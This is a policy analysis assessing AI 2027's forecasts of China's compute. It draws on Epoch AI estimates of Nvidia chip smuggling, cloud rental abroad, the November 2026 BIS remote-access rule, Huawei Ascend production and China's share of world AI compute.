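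In the largest prosecution, the US Justice Department charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used that many servers, and most of them went to China through brokers who worked closely with the defendants. The indictment is explicit only about servers worth $510 million, which it says arrived in April and May 2025.

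Other chains are much smaller and pass through more countries. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of multimillion-dollar contracts with companies that had no credentials.

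Sellers' own checks are a weak obstacle to smuggling. CNAS (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Epoch AI adds that the order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia's staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but it still counts the chips as diverted by smugglers.

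### Epoch AI's estimate

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total once from diversions out of the supply chain and once from sales in China. The total covers only chips that physically reached China in 2024 and 2025, not rented computing.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations of diversion from indictments and press investigations. These cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. About nine tenths of this comes from two cases, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100e) and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (about 111,000). Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that journalists and investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a median of 25%. It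 drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud to set that median.

Epoch AI put these ranges into a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for each uncertain quantity. The median result was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

A rough version with single values shows where the width comes from. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints are 106,000 and 55,000 H100e, and the ten smaller cases add 28,000, for a total of 189,000. Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of the reports is 80%, which leaves 151,000. Then:

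*151,000 ÷ 25% ≈ 600,000 H100e*

*151,000 ÷ 80% ≈ 190,000 H100e*

*151,000 ÷ 10% ≈ 1.5M H100e*

The detection rate alone therefore accounts for nearly the whole interval, and it is the number with the least evidence behind it. (A footnote in the report gives its upper end as 60% instead of 80%, which would raise the low result to about 250,000.)

For the second estimate, Epoch AI followed an earlier CNAS model and multiplied the number of vendors in China by the chips each sold. It assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when reporters published less about them. It assumed that each vendor sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and more during the H20 block of April to July 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of AI chips in those months, and that one reseller handled almost $400 million of them. Epoch AI also allowed for buyers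 who import chips without a vendor. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI's final figure is a weighted average of the two simulations, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 and 3% of the world's. Averaging makes the interval narrower than either simulation's, which is justified to the extent that their errors are independent. Both draw on some of the same press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably a little larger.

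Customs records offer a partial check on the smuggling estimate. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Supermicro case's price per unit of compute, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Customs records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods changing hands in a third port, but a gap this large fits well with smuggling on the scale of the estimate.

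### Comparison with the forecast

The 660,000 estimate covers two years, so it is not directly comparable to the scenario's 450,000 for one year. Epoch AI also gives separate medians of 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure overlaps with the first half of the forecast's period.

| | Forecast, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Estimate for 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 60,000 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
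| Smuggled compute, H100e | 450,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.29M |
| H100e per chip | 7.5 | 1.7 | |

The forecast of the total looks accurate. It falls within the interval even at Dean's own conversion rate, which lowers the forecast to 300,000. Other researchers' numbers are somewhat lower but also compatible with the forecast. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected about 312,000 H100e for 2025 because he expected fewer smuggled chips and a smaller share of Blackwells among them.

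AI 2027 was less accurate about the smuggling trade. It predicted that smugglers would move 60,000 of Nvidia's best machines, but Epoch AI estimates almost five times as many chips, about half of them from the older Hopper generation. A trade of that size needs many more shipments and middlemen, which gives investigators more chances to find it.

Evidence is missing for the first half of 2026. Smuggling may have slowed after investigators disrupted several large operations, but high prices for banned servers in China also gave smugglers a strong incentive to continue. If the rate fell by half in early 2026, smugglers would have brought in about 360,000 H100e over the twelve months the forecast covers, which would still be close enough to count as a success.

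### The prosecutions and Megaspeed

Under the Trump administration, American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department on 17 November. No court has yet tested most of these allegations. One of the firmer cases is against Hao Global, whose plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Singapore has also brought cases, and authorities there arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS.

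Megaspeed affects the estimates more than any of these cases except Supermicro, but its case is unproven. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is the 50,000 chips in Epoch AI's table. Those chips may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't count, so Epoch AI's range for the number that reached China starts at zero.

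In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export violations involving Megaspeed. In June 2025 its agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In its statement, it referred to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and announced no charges.

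Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025, partly over possible false declarations in purchases of servers. According to the Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), the authorities found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed a crime, though they suspected her of giving inaccurate information about her role. Megaspeed told the Associated Press that its business is "legitimate and lawful", and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

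On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations. Anyone who wants to send them American technology now needs a licence, which BIS will deny by default. The rule's stated reason, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. BIS did not say that any diversion had happened. Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that both governments' investigations are still open.

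If Megaspeed diverted no chips, the rough calculation above would drop from about 600,000 H100e to 430,000. That is still more than half of Epoch AI's final estimate, so smuggling would remain a major source of China's compute.

### Renting the same chips abroad

Renting chips abroad requires no brokers or false paperwork. For example, a data-center operator in Malaysia legally imports Nvidia chips, and a Chinese company contracts to use some of them. The company sends its code and data over the network and downloads the finished model, while the chips stay in Malaysia. Since October 2023, Chinese-headquartered companies have needed a licence to buy such chips, even for a site abroad, but they generally did not need one to rent them.

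The distinction comes from how BIS interpreted the word "export". For almost twenty years, under its guidance, providing computing power over the cloud did not count as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Suppliers still had to check customers against sanctions lists and avoid forbidden uses, such as weapons work. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around controls on physical chips. Renting gives them a working cluster with technical support, and possibly newer chips than any smuggler can offer.

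No good figure exists for how much computing Chinese companies rent. One range in circulation is about 670,000 to 9 million H100e. Researchers can use production and trade data to estimate how many chips China makes or imports. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that cloud providers do not publish how much capacity Chinese customers use, and apparently do not tell the US government either. Washington also set no limit on how much a customer could rent.

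An analyst therefore has to start with the cloud companies' total capacity and guess what fraction serves Chinese customers. Because the capacity is so large, a small change in the guess changes the estimate a lot. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22M H100e at the end of 2025, so each percentage point of it is 220,000 H100e. The low end of the range would be 3% of that stock and the high end about 40%. Chinese customers are unlikely to have been using 40% of the world's AI compute through rental alone, so the high end makes more sense as a limit on what they could have rented. Contracts through foreign subsidiaries make the estimate harder, because the provider may not know who the customer's parent company is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a know-your-customer scheme, in which providers verify and report who uses their chips,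 before it can enforce even its existing policies.

AI 2027 leaves rented compute out of its main text. Only Dean's supplement counts compute in Malaysia and Singapore, where it makes up 4.5 of the 14 percentage points he assigns to Chinese users in late 2024, almost a third. The omission doesn't affect the forecast for chips inside China, but it matters a good deal for the conclusions AI 2027 draws from that forecast. Adding even the low estimate of rented compute would give Chinese companies over a fifth more compute than they have in the scenario.

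Rented chips also do not fit AI 2027's account of centralization. Beijing can order Alibaba to hand over its servers in Inner Mongolia, but it cannot move a Malaysian company's chips to a secure site at Tianwan. Renting has two effects that AI 2027 leaves out. It eases the companies' chip shortage, which reduces the pressure to pool the chips they have, and it leaves them dependent on Washington, which can restrict access whenever it chooses.

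### The rule of November 2026

The United States used that power on 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule from BIS took effect. Such a rule applies immediately but stays open to public comment, in this case until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts rental by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to some overseas data centers. The requirement covers data centers that give "significant" volumes of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work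 over a network count as one, and the requirement also applies when an operator later switches chips to Chinese customers.

A data center could reach that threshold with 95 ordinary eight-chip servers, or 760 chips, while companies train leading models on tens of thousands. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. That exemption is valuable to a company like ByteDance.

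The second provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer there, unless the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files regular reports. An American cloud company can therefore continue to build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's government is studying the rule, which could end the region's data-center boom.

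| Requirement | Start or deadline |
|---|---|
| Licences for new chips to data centers that serve Chinese firms | 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
| End of the grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way | 30 days later, about 19 December 2026 |
| Licences for data centers that already serve Chinese firms above the threshold | 90 days later, about 17 February 2027 |

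The rule arrived nine months before the scenario's own tightening in August 2027, and it mainly targeted diversion and the use of foreign data centers. It came too late to affect the forecast for mid-2026, so the scenario's assumption of leaky controls held through that period. The assumption is now in doubt for 2027. If the rule works, Chinese companies will enter that year with less access to foreign compute than they had in 2026, just when the scenario depends on DeepCent keeping up.

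### Whether BIS can enforce it

BIS has been slow to act. It put Megaspeed on the Entity List about two years after opening its investigation and 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The AI Futures Project puts the agency's budget at around $200 million, less than a tenth of the value of the chips in the Supermicro case. Its staff must now also process licences for five more countries and for data centers around the world. In its statement, the Justice Department cites an eighteenfold increase in export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration, but fines come after the chips have moved.

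It is also unclear how committed the agency's leaders are. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly stalled earlier curbs, so the announcement reads as though the department wanted to distance itself from a rule it has to enforce.

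Companies could evade the rule in several ways. The licence requirement for data centers depends on what the supplier knows, and shell companies can hide a customer's real owners. The rule requires suppliers to investigate direct and indirect ownership, but even C4ADS, which specializes in such investigations, could say only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. A Chinese company could also rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected data centers. That would be awkward for training a large model, which needs fast links between chips, but would work well for running trained models. The exemption for recommender systems is also difficult to police, because the same chips can rank videos and train language models.

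The legal basis is also uncertain. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes what many see as a gap in BIS's powers over cloud services. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to close that gap, but the bill still needs approval from the Senate and the president. Without it, BIS has regulated the shipment of chips instead of their rental. This appears to leave out data centers inside the United States, since chips there are never exported. It also makes the rule weaker against chips already installed abroad. Operators of those chips who keep serving Chinese customers without a licence "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

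Even so, rental should be easier to control than smuggling. A large cloud company has a known address and a contract with each customer. It also has much more to lose than a broker with a shell company, because it will want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips and could be cut off. The first real test comes in mid-February 2027, when existing data centers must have licences or stop providing Chinese companies with significant amounts of compute.

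## Chip production inside China

AI 2027 forecasts that Huawei's 2M Ascend 910Cs will be the largest source of new Chinese compute from mid-2025 to mid-2026. It counts them as 800,000 H100 equivalents and puts Chinese chips about three years behind the American-Taiwanese frontier. This supply depends on whether China can get chipmaking machines, foundry services and memory. The United States controls access to these too, but its rules on selling and renting Nvidia chips don't directly affect the supply.

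### Making an AI chip

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. A company such as Nvidia or Huawei designs the logic die, and a foundry prints copies of it onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into individual dies. A memory maker supplies the HBM. A packaging firm then mounts the dies and memory side by side on an interposer, a layer of silicon with very dense wiring.

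China's main problem is manufacturing chips, not designing them. In a study of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI ranks the company among the most capable engineering organizations in the world. But the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which export controls keep out of China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines. This is slow and expensive, and Epoch AI expects it to take SMIC no further than a 5-nanometer-class process before the end of the decade.

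SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put its yield, the fraction of dies that work, below 50%, against TSMC's 90% on a comparable process. Large dies suffer most, because a single defect can ruin a whole die:

*yield = e^(−defect density × die area)*

Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimeters and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimeter die would have a yield of 12%. The formula also helps explain Huawei's latest design. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At this defect density, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. More of them also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many good dies per wafer.

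Even with poor yields, SMIC can probably print enough dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calculates that Ascend production needs at most 20,000.

Memory is the tighter limit. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In October 2026 CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to start producing HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, within two months. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. A month later no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, according to *China's memory giants have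 a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

China is relatively strong in chip packaging. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, and Epoch AI finds that American controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding dies together.

### Two million 910Cs

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5M in 2026. AI 2027's forecast covers the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The Chinese financial site 中财网's *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. That implies 286,000 in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 514,000 of Epoch's 2025 estimate for the second half. Huawei's total for the forecast period would then be about 1.1M chips, a little over half of what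 AI 2027 predicted.

AI 2027 also undervalued each chip, counting a 910C as 0.4 H100e. The 910C's published speed is 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for an H100, so it counts as 0.76 H100e. The lower figure fits the older 910B, which does 376 trillion (0.38 H100e) and has half as much logic silicon. The forecast's 2M may have been a count of dies, two of which go into each 910C.

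At the published speed, 2M 910Cs would equal 1.5M H100e. That would raise the forecast's figure for China's new compute from 1.5M to 2.2M H100e, and its figure for China's total in mid-2026 from 3M to 3.7M. But the published speed overstates the chip's performance. In DeepSeek's tests, according to Blablová and Rahman, a 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, which would make the 2M chips equal to 1.2M H100e.

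The table uses published chip speeds to convert estimated output into H100e. Chips made in late 2025 are treated as 910Cs, and those made in early 2026 are assumed to be a mix of 910Cs and the first Ascend 950s. Each 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e.

| | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 514,000 | 0.76 | 390,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 572,000 | 0.6 | 340,000 |
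| Estimated total | 1.09M | 0.67 | 730,000 |
| Forecast | 2M | 0.4 | 800,000 |

The two errors almost cancel out. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute to Huawei, so including other designers, such as Cambricon, would bring the total to roughly 900,000 H100e. The forecast for compute from domestic chips was therefore about right, even though the predicted number of 910Cs was far too high.

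At least some of these chips contained foreign parts. A teardown found that the 910C had logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had ordered the dies through another Chinese company, Sophgo, despite American controls. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that there were more than 2 million of these dies. Using a model, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 through 2025. If a fifth of the packages failed, that output would have used about 1.9 million dies, so TSMC's dies could have covered nearly all of it. SMIC also made some dies, but it is unclear how many.

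Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026, and it divides that year's production by source of memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
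| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, and Downing's account suggests that even the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. By these estimates, only 16% of Huawei's chips in 2026 have Chinese HBM. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, it would produce only about 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, slightly more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects for 2026 from all sources. AI 2027's forecast was therefore right partly because of a stockpile that Huawei can't easily replace.

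Washington has since made Huawei's old route to TSMC harder to repeat, though too late to stop the dies that went into the 910C. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, foundries and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. The BIS rule of November 2026 gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is not approved or authorized, according to Morrison Foerster. 이 (2026) explains in a Korean trade newspaper article, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms may lose business because of it.

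### Testing "three years behind"

AI 2027 doesn't define what its chips are three years behind in, and the answer depends heavily on what one measures.

In peak performance, the 910C lies between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and H100 of 2022, so in 2025 it was three to five years behind. The Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half as many as an H100. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei is three to four years behind and will stay there until at least 2030. A stricter test is how long after the H100's release Huawei matches it on paper. The next chip, the Ascend 960, should do so if it doubles the 950's speed as planned. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei now expects the 960DT version to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, which would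 still be more than four years after the H100.

The 950 is rated at about 0.5 H100e, down from 0.76 for the 910C. Huawei gave up some computing power for dies that SMIC can make in quantity. But the 950 can work directly with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which recent AI models increasingly use. This may explain why Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200. The 950 reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, about what an H100 does with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's current B300 does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, almost seven times as many, and Epoch AI expects the gap to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027.

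SMIC's manufacturing process is much further behind than Huawei's chips are. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. SMIC's process falls between TSMC's 7-nanometer and 5-nanometer generations, which entered mass production in 2018 and 2020, so the lag is six to eight years. Huawei can partly make up for this lag by putting more silicon into each package.

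In large linked systems, Huawei is hardly behind at all. It presented CloudMatrix 384 in April 2025, a week after AI 2027 appeared and within months of the first deliveries of Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72. CloudMatrix joins 384 910Cs across 16 racks with optical links, while the NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. At published speeds:

*CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 752 trillion ≈ 289,000 trillion operations per second*

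*NVL72: 72 × 2,250 trillion = 162,000 trillion operations per second*

Huawei's system is about 1.8 times as fast as Nvidia's, but it uses more than five times as many chips. Its links are also slower, at 400 gigabytes per second for each chip compared with Nvidia's 900.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 and will connect 8,192 chips. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Data that travels from one end of the system to the other passes through shared links, where it may be delayed. Huawei has not published the figures that would show how much this slows the system.

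| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Peak performance of a chip | Three to five years |
| Manufacturing process | Six to eight years |
| Large linked systems | Under a year |

AI 2027's "about three years" slightly understates the lag of Huawei's chips, but it is close enough to Epoch AI's estimate of three to four years to count as correct. It is wrong for SMIC's process, and it would have led readers to expect much less from Huawei's systems than they delivered.

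Judging by its roadmap, Huawei is unlikely to close the gap by 2027, the scenario's decisive year. It plans to double performance with the 960 and again with the 970 in late 2028. The 970 would come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% more transistors per square millimeter, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies and packages, which fail more often and cost more when they do. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, a technique called LogicFolding. It is trying this on phone chips first, because they are small and run cool, and doesn't plan to use it in an Ascend until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

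### Running models and training them

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips. The company said the system was already handling substantial live traffic on Ascend 950 hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, users' requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

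Those are good speeds for a commercial service, but they depend on reusing earlier work. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that DeepSeek used the 950DT and that 97.2% of the input was already in a cache. The chips therefore had to process only about 2,800 new tokens for an average request. DeepSeek didn't say what share of its traffic runs on Huawei chips, and the same software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell.

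The statement applies only to inference. Slow links and faults do much more harm in training, where all the chips work on the same task. Huawei also designed the 950 mainly for inference. The 950PR has cheaper memory, which suits reading a prompt because that step needs a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of the 950PR, which speeds up writing the answer because the chip must reread the model's parameters for every token.

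Chinese chips have a much weaker record in training. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024. As of mid-2025, Huawei had trained models on its own chips, but only on several thousand at a time.

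Much of the difficulty is with CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Developers have complained of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software ecosystem mature. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. They argue that each company can supply what the other lacks, because DeepSeek cannot buy enough chips and Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove that its chips work. The December release supports them on inference. Settling the rest would require evidence of a large training run on Ascend chips.

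The weakness of Huawei's chips in training matters less to AI 2027's forecast than it might seem, because Dean expects the leading AI company to spend only 40% of its 2026 compute on training runs and 6% on research experiments. He expects the other 54% to go to serving customers, generating training data, automating research and monitoring, which mostly involve running models. Chinese companies could use Huawei's chips for that work, as Beijing wants and as Tencent and ByteDance have planned.

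### What the Compute Forecast left out

After Huawei presented CloudMatrix, some readers objected that Dean's supplement had left out Chinese chip production. His production section covers TSMC's wafers and packaging and SK Hynix's memory, and he projects the rest of the market from these. It has no estimates of SMIC's wafers or yields, or of CXMT's memory. They considered this a serious gap because AI 2027 depends on running large reasoning models very fast. That requires many chips with fast connections between them, and CloudMatrix showed that Huawei could build such a system.

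The AI Futures Project replied that it had counted Chinese chips in Dean's section on who owns the world's compute, which assumes that China will produce large quantities of chips about three years behind Nvidia's. It added that its estimate included the Huawei chips with TSMC dies. It also argued that CloudMatrix needs about twice as much wafer and memory area as Nvidia's system for the same performance, which might double the manufacturing cost. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, so at double the cost they would get about an eighth as much compute.

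The reply is mostly convincing that the omission was small. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, and Huawei's 880,000 is less than 4% of that, so adding SMIC and CXMT to Dean's model would hardly have changed the world total. The critics' objection still has merit, because domestic chips make up more than half of China's new compute in the forecast. With a model of memory supply, Dean could have warned that the stockpile would run out in 2026.

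The factor of two also needs updating. It referred to chips with Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, and the AI Futures Project expected Chinese parts to cost more. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei's chips may cost little extra for a company that mainly serves users.

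### State support and the effect of the controls

The Chinese government decided to build up its chip industry well before the American controls of October 2022. A national plan from 2017 listed hardware as one of China's weak points in AI. The main state investment fund for chips, often called the Big Fund, dates from 2014. Its third phase, set up in May 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Blablová and Rahman write that SMIC has received significant state support and needs it because its yields are low.

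The government also increases demand for Chinese chips by pressing companies to buy them and restricting imports of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese suppliers are under pressure to cover up to 80% of domestic demand. It also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that they would take about half of the market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Revenue of $12 billion from 1.5M chips would average only $8,000 per chip. Many of these chips are the cheaper 950PR, but the low average also suggests that customers may pay much less for the 950DT than Epoch AI assumes.

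It is harder to tell whether American controls sped up Chinese production. In a speech described in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, Huawei's Eric Xu said they did, because they forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete. The rise in Huawei's output, from a reported 200,000 910Bs in 2024 to an estimated 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, supports his claim. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, over 90% of it from China. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article, quotes observers who call the move to domestic chips irreversible, whatever Washington does. However, SMIC's revenue is weak evidence about AI chips because much of it comes from simpler products, such as power-management chips.

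The 2025 increase came largely from foreign dies and memory that Huawei obtained and stockpiled despite the controls, so it is not good evidence that China has learned to make these parts itself. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC at 7 nanometers and capped Huawei's progress. Epoch AI also concludes that the controls have made Huawei's progress slower and more expensive.

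Export controls can both help and hold back Chinese chipmakers. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while restrictions on lithography machines and HBM limit what Huawei can deliver. In 2026, the Chinese government turned away Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell, so part of the demand for Huawei's chips that year came from Chinese policy. Without any controls, Huawei would probably have kept ordering its dies from TSMC. SMIC would then have made fewer AI chips, but Huawei could have sold more and better ones.

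## China's share of the world's AI compute

AI 2027 predicted that the chips China had bought, smuggled and made would add up to 3M H100e by mid-2026, about 12% of the world's AI compute. Based on Epoch AI's data, the real total was probably between 2.4M and 3.2M H100e. That is only 8% to 10% of the world's AI compute, because the rest of the world acquired chips faster than AI 2027 predicted.

### How to count a country's chips

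Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips in China, so analysts reconstruct one from sales, customs records and estimates of Chinese production.

Sales figures come mostly from chip companies' reports to investors. Epoch AI puts China at 19% of Nvidia's data-center sales when the H800 was legal to export there and about 13% when the H20 was. These revenue shares overstate the compute China received. Chinese companies paid almost $18 billion for H20s with the processing performance of about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e), compared with about $18,000 per H100e for the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case.

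Customs records show where chips went after the sale. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI can trace them from there to the countries that import them. But Taiwan records the country a server is shipped to, while China records the country where it was made. If a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China's import records are therefore a useful place to look for smuggled chips.

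Neither method works for chips that China makes itself. For those, analysts rely on company filings and on estimates of how many dies and memory stacks the manufacturers can get.

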